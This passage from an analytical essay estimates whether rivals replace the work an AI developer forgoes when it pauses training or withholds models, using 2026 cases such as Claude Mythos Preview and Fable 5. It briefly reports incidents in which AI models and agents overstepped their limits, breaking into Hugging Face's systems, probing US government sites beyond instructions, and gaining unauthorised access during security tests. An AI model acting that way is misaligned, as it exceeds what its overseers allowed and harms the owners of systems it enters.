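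A developer that sincerely believes the replacement argument should want joint limits, because rivals bound by the same limits cannot take over the work. Similarly, forecast leakage falls when more countries price carbon. But cement companies asked for an exemption, which benefits them whether or not their fear of leakage is genuine.

However, a company risks little by endorsing a joint limit that may never come into force. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A limit on the pace of progress could protect the leader from competitors trying to catch up. The favourable responses from Altman and Musk are harder to explain this way, but they committed neither man's company to anything. In February, Karnofsky had read such offers more generously, arguing that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose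 a draw.

Actions that a developer takes alone are better evidence. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for others. If its competitors did the same, Anthropic could get the evidence about them that its own commitments to delay require, and would find it harder to claim ignorance. On 30 November it went further. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a product gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, which is the risk that the replacement argument warns about. The pause applies to releases, though, and Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

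A developer selling shares has a reason to claim the opposite, that rivals could not easily replace it. Investors pay more for a company whose lead is hard to copy, so a developer that exaggerated how replaceable it was would give them a reason to pay less. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their software and compliance systems cannot easily leave. Models that anyone can download have narrowed the performance gap but have not matched this hold on customers.

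Both claims can be true, because R can differ depending on whether it measures abilities or customers. Rivals might match a cancelled model's abilities within a year or so but win only a few of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic would then lose much less revenue, and probably less influence, from a pause of a few months than its policy implies.

Coleman's method of comparing what companies tell regulators and shareholders gives a mixed result for Anthropic. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic says that it will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic therefore tells investors and the public the same thing about replacement, whereas the oil companies told their two audiences different things. This consistency supports the replacement claim only modestly,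 because companies list every serious threat in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic is less consistent about the danger, since it tells investors that it needs recursive self-improvement to compete, but a month before the filing Amodei had written that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

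## Testing AI replacement claims against events

Leading AI developers held back several times in 2026, mostly after security incidents, so outsiders can start to compare replacement claims with events.

### What a test needs

As with carbon leakage, a test needs a dated act of restraint, a measure of what rivals did afterwards, and an estimate of what they would have done anyway. The replacement ratio is then:

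R = (what rivals did − what they would have done anyway) ÷ what the developer gave up

The middle term is the hardest to estimate because companies rarely publish their plans. Suppose a developer finishes a model and holds it back for 100 days, but a rival releases an equally capable model on day 60, so the public has one for the last 40 days. If the rival had already scheduled its release for day 70, the developer's restraint brought it forward by only 10 days. The rival therefore replaced 10% of what the developer gave up, and R is 10%. Counting all 40 days would wrongly give 40%, because the public would have had the rival's model for 30 of them anyway.

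| Rival's original release date | Days brought forward | R |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Day 70 | 10 | 10% |
| Day 85 | 25 | 25% |
| Day 100 or later | 40 | 40% |

An outsider sees the same release on day 60 in every row.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, uses three months as a rough figure for the length of a new training run. A model released a few weeks after a rival's pause was therefore almost certainly already in training when the pause began. The pause may have changed the model's release date, price or safeguards, but not the decision to build it.

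Even if R is zero in this example, holding back delays public access by 60 days at most.

### The cases of 2026

No leading AI developer has stopped permanently, so the record consists of short pauses, late model releases, and models that temporarily left the market.

| Event | Length | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training in the summer | Two weeks, longer for its largest run | Uninformative |
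| OpenAI pauses training again in September | Under two weeks | Uninformative |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training in the summer | Several weeks | Uninformative |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | 63 days until it released a similar model to everyone | Low replacement |
| A US government order leads Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | High replacement of customers, but weakly |
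| Anthropic keeps a stronger model for internal use | Open-ended | Uninformative |

### The training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and reported that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

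The second pause followed reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing the incidents on 25 September. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it lasted less than two weeks on either start date.

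Neither pause was long enough to test the replacement claim. A rival could not have trained a new model in response within two weeks, and measures of AI progress cannot detect the effect of so short a pause. OpenAI also left its rivals very little to replace. It kept its staff and chips and continued to sell its existing models, so customers had no new reason to leave.

The large run that OpenAI put on hold might eventually be more informative, because a delay of several months would give rivals time to respond. But OpenAI's August announcement did not give the run's size or a date for resuming it, and nobody can calculate the denominator of R without both.

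Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also paused some of its training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic was reacting to incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. So although the pause looks like a negative R, with one company's restraint leading to another's, OpenAI's pause may not have caused it. Both companies also faced pressure from within. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with both pauses.

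OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face did influence Anthropic, which looked for similar incidents and paused because of what it found. If OpenAI had stopped training without explaining why, Anthropic might have had no reason to investigate. The episode is therefore better evidence that disclosure influences other developers than that restraint does.

Anthropic's public position was a poor guide to its actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Its partial pause began after the July incidents and was mostly over by the end of August, so it was probably under way when Anthropic made that argument. An observer relying on Anthropic's statements would have recorded it as a rival that refused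 to slow down.

Anthropic had also slowed some of its work in the spring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Rivals could have won customers from Anthropic as a result, but they could hardly have responded to a freeze they didn't know about, so the freeze is a poor test of how rivals react to restraint.

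### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, called the model a step up from its predecessors. Anthropic gave the model only to selected government and technology partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure could find and fix their security flaws.

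OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. According to The Decoder, AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview in cyberattack tests and slightly better on isolated expert-level tasks. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post on 30 April that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

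Anthropic therefore held back for 63 days, and GPT-5.5 was on the market for the last 47 of them, so R was at most 75% on this measure. R would be that high only if OpenAI had planned to withhold GPT-5.5 until June and changed its mind because of Anthropic. It is much more likely that OpenAI built the model for its own reasons and would have released it in the spring regardless. If Anthropic's decision brought the release forward by a week, R was 11%.

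The case is evidence for low replacement, but it also supports another part of Anthropic's argument, that others will build comparable systems. Anthropic's partners had only a 16-day head start before a model with similar abilities was available to everyone. OpenAI could still monitor and block its users, which is impossible with a model that anyone can download.

Rivals' releases may also lead a developer to end its restraint sooner. In late May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to offer everyone the kind of model it had considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic credited its progress on safeguards for the change. Competition from GPT-5.5 may also have played a part, but the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

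By August Anthropic had another model that it did not intend to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and reserved for internal use. Anthropic has given up selling this model but can still use it in research, so even a good estimate of R would apply only to the public release.

### The model that the government took off the market

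On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Researchers at Amazon had used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic disabled the model worldwide on the day of the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

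A forced withdrawal is in some ways a better test than a voluntary pause. Anthropic did not choose the date, so it could not pick a moment when it had little to lose, and rivals had no time to prepare. The disadvantage is that the government might have restricted a rival's model too. OpenAI had to give officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them more widely in July. MarketScale reports that OpenAI previewed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, "on schedule" on 26 June. If that is right, OpenAI did not bring the preview forward to take advantage of Anthropic's withdrawal.

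*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of 9–15 June to 17.6% in the week of 23–29 June. Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes the GLM models, rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

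Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. The suspension had begun only four days earlier, too late to have caused Z.ai to build the model. The launch seems to have contributed more to GLM's rise than the suspension did. GLM models processed about 63 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early June. In the three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, this fell to between 36 and 50 billion, then jumped to 262 billion on the day of the announcement. The fall was partly a weekend effect, and some of Fable's users may have been waiting for a good alternative, but the suspension alone produced no visible rise in GLM's traffic.

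The starting share of zero is also doubtful, because at 63 billion tokens a day GLM would have had about 1.5% of the traffic.

OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5%. This gain is clearer evidence that customers switched, because OpenAI had no new model on general release in June. But its share had been 3.4% in the first week of June, so at least some of the rise may be ordinary fluctuation.

Like the import shares in the French study of carbon leakage, these shares do not give a ratio on their own, because every point Anthropic loses is automatically a point gained elsewhere. Calculating R also requires the total traffic OpenRouter would have carried if Fable 5 had stayed available. The actual total in the last week of June was 32 trillion tokens. The table assumes that Anthropic would have kept its 20.7% share.

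| Total without the suspension (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's loss | Rivals' gain | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 32.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 33 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 17% |

Changing the assumed total by 3% moves R from 100% to 17%. Weekly traffic had grown from 24 to 32 trillion tokens within the month, so nobody can estimate a week's traffic to within 3%.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Epoch AI points out that most Claude users probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Developers who do can switch models easily, so OpenRouter data probably overstate how readily Anthropic's customers leave. Even so, most of Anthropic's OpenRouter customers appear to have stayed. Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic in late June was lower than in the week Fable 5 launched but higher than in the week before the launch, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

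The case leans towards high replacement mainly because some customers had good alternatives and could move within days. Its effect may also outlast the suspension. The post describes companies preparing to switch between several suppliers, which would make it easier to replace the next supplier that withdraws.

An earlier dispute is less useful for estimating R. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The designation stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using any of Anthropic's products, so a rival that gained would have taken over ordinary work Anthropic wanted to keep as well as the work it had refused. Dividing that gain by the refused work alone would overstate R.

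### How quickly rivals match a leading model

If events provide little evidence about R, the speed at which rivals catch up might seem a reasonable substitute. GPT-5.5 shows that leading American companies can be weeks apart. Most published estimates of this lag concern Chinese models and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), two groups that overlap a great deal. The official testers in the table are AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

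| Source | Models that trail | What it measured | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyberattacks | About 4 months |
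| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on cyberattacks seems to have shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag depends on the test. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

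All these figures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leaders were at the follower's present level, from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. The backward-looking gap is easier to measure, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs the forward-looking one. Even a correct forecast of that gap would be the wrong number for a replacement claim, because it assumes that the leader carries on, whereas the claim is about how fast the follower would move if the leader stopped.

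### When followers depend on the leader

A leader's work can help followers catch up quickly. They can reconstruct its methods, hire its researchers, or train on its models' answers (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI notes that several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

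Distillation can transfer a lot of ability with relatively little computing power. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. One smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6%, but another, with only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. It estimates, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by several times, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

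Suppose a leader uses 100 units of computing power to train a model, and a follower can put in 10 units every three months. If distillation cuts the follower's requirement to a quarter, it needs 25 units and catches up 7.5 months after the leader's release. Without a leader to learn from, it needs all 100 units and takes 30 months. A study of this industry would correctly measure a lag of 7.5 months. But if the leader cancelled the model because it expected others to have it within eight months, that expectation would be wrong, because the 7.5-month lag depends on the leader's release.

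In this example, the follower spends its whole budget either way, so R measured in computing power is zero. Measured by ability, R is negative, because the leader's absence sets the follower back by 22.5 months. Real followers would probably lose less, since they also invent methods and could still copy models already on the market. Still, Epoch AI expects that leaders who keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers will make it harder for others to keep up.

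Anthropic itself argues that Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in US export controls on chips. It has an interest in saying so, because stricter controls would hold back its competitors. But if it is right, its argument weakens the claim that China would replace American developers who stopped, because an American halt would slow Chinese developers to the extent that they rely on American models.

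This objection is much weaker when only one company stops. If Anthropic withdrew its models, followers could distil OpenAI's instead, and they would have learned roughly as much about cyberattacks from GPT-5.5 as from Mythos Preview. Followers' dependence on leaders lowers R substantially only if nearly all the leaders stop, or if they all keep their best models private.

### Where the customers, staff and chips would go

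The argument for high replacement is that a company that stops permanently releases its customers, researchers and chips to other developers. The customers still want the product, the researchers still want to work on AI, and someone still owns the chips. The pauses of 2026 released none of these, so the lack of much visible replacement during them is weak evidence against the argument.

Chips are probably the most important of the three. Epoch AI considers computing power the main factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If Anthropic closed, the owners of the data centres it rents would look for other tenants, and rivals short of chips would want the space. R for existing chips could be close to 100% within months. It would be lower for chips not yet made, because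 suppliers would build fewer data centres after losing one of their largest customers.

A company that pauses can keep its methods secret, but if it closes, hundreds of employees will take their knowledge of those methods to its competitors. Rivals might then advance faster than they would have by distilling its models. According to Epoch AI, researchers already move both ways between the richest developers and smaller ones such as Mistral.

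All three effects are strongest when a single American company stops. In that case, R could be high even though no event in 2026 has shown that it is.

If every American developer stopped, export controls would keep most of their chips from going to China, unless the government relaxed the controls or Chinese companies smuggled chips or rented them through the cloud. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Chinese developers would gain customers abroad, but they would lose the American models they learn from. R should therefore be lower than if only one company stopped, at least for the first few years, while China's own chip production remains limited.

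No country has tried this. Condon quotes President Trump as saying, shortly after OpenAI's second pause, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". A long lead is usually a reason to think a pause would be less risky, since the follower would need more time to catch up.
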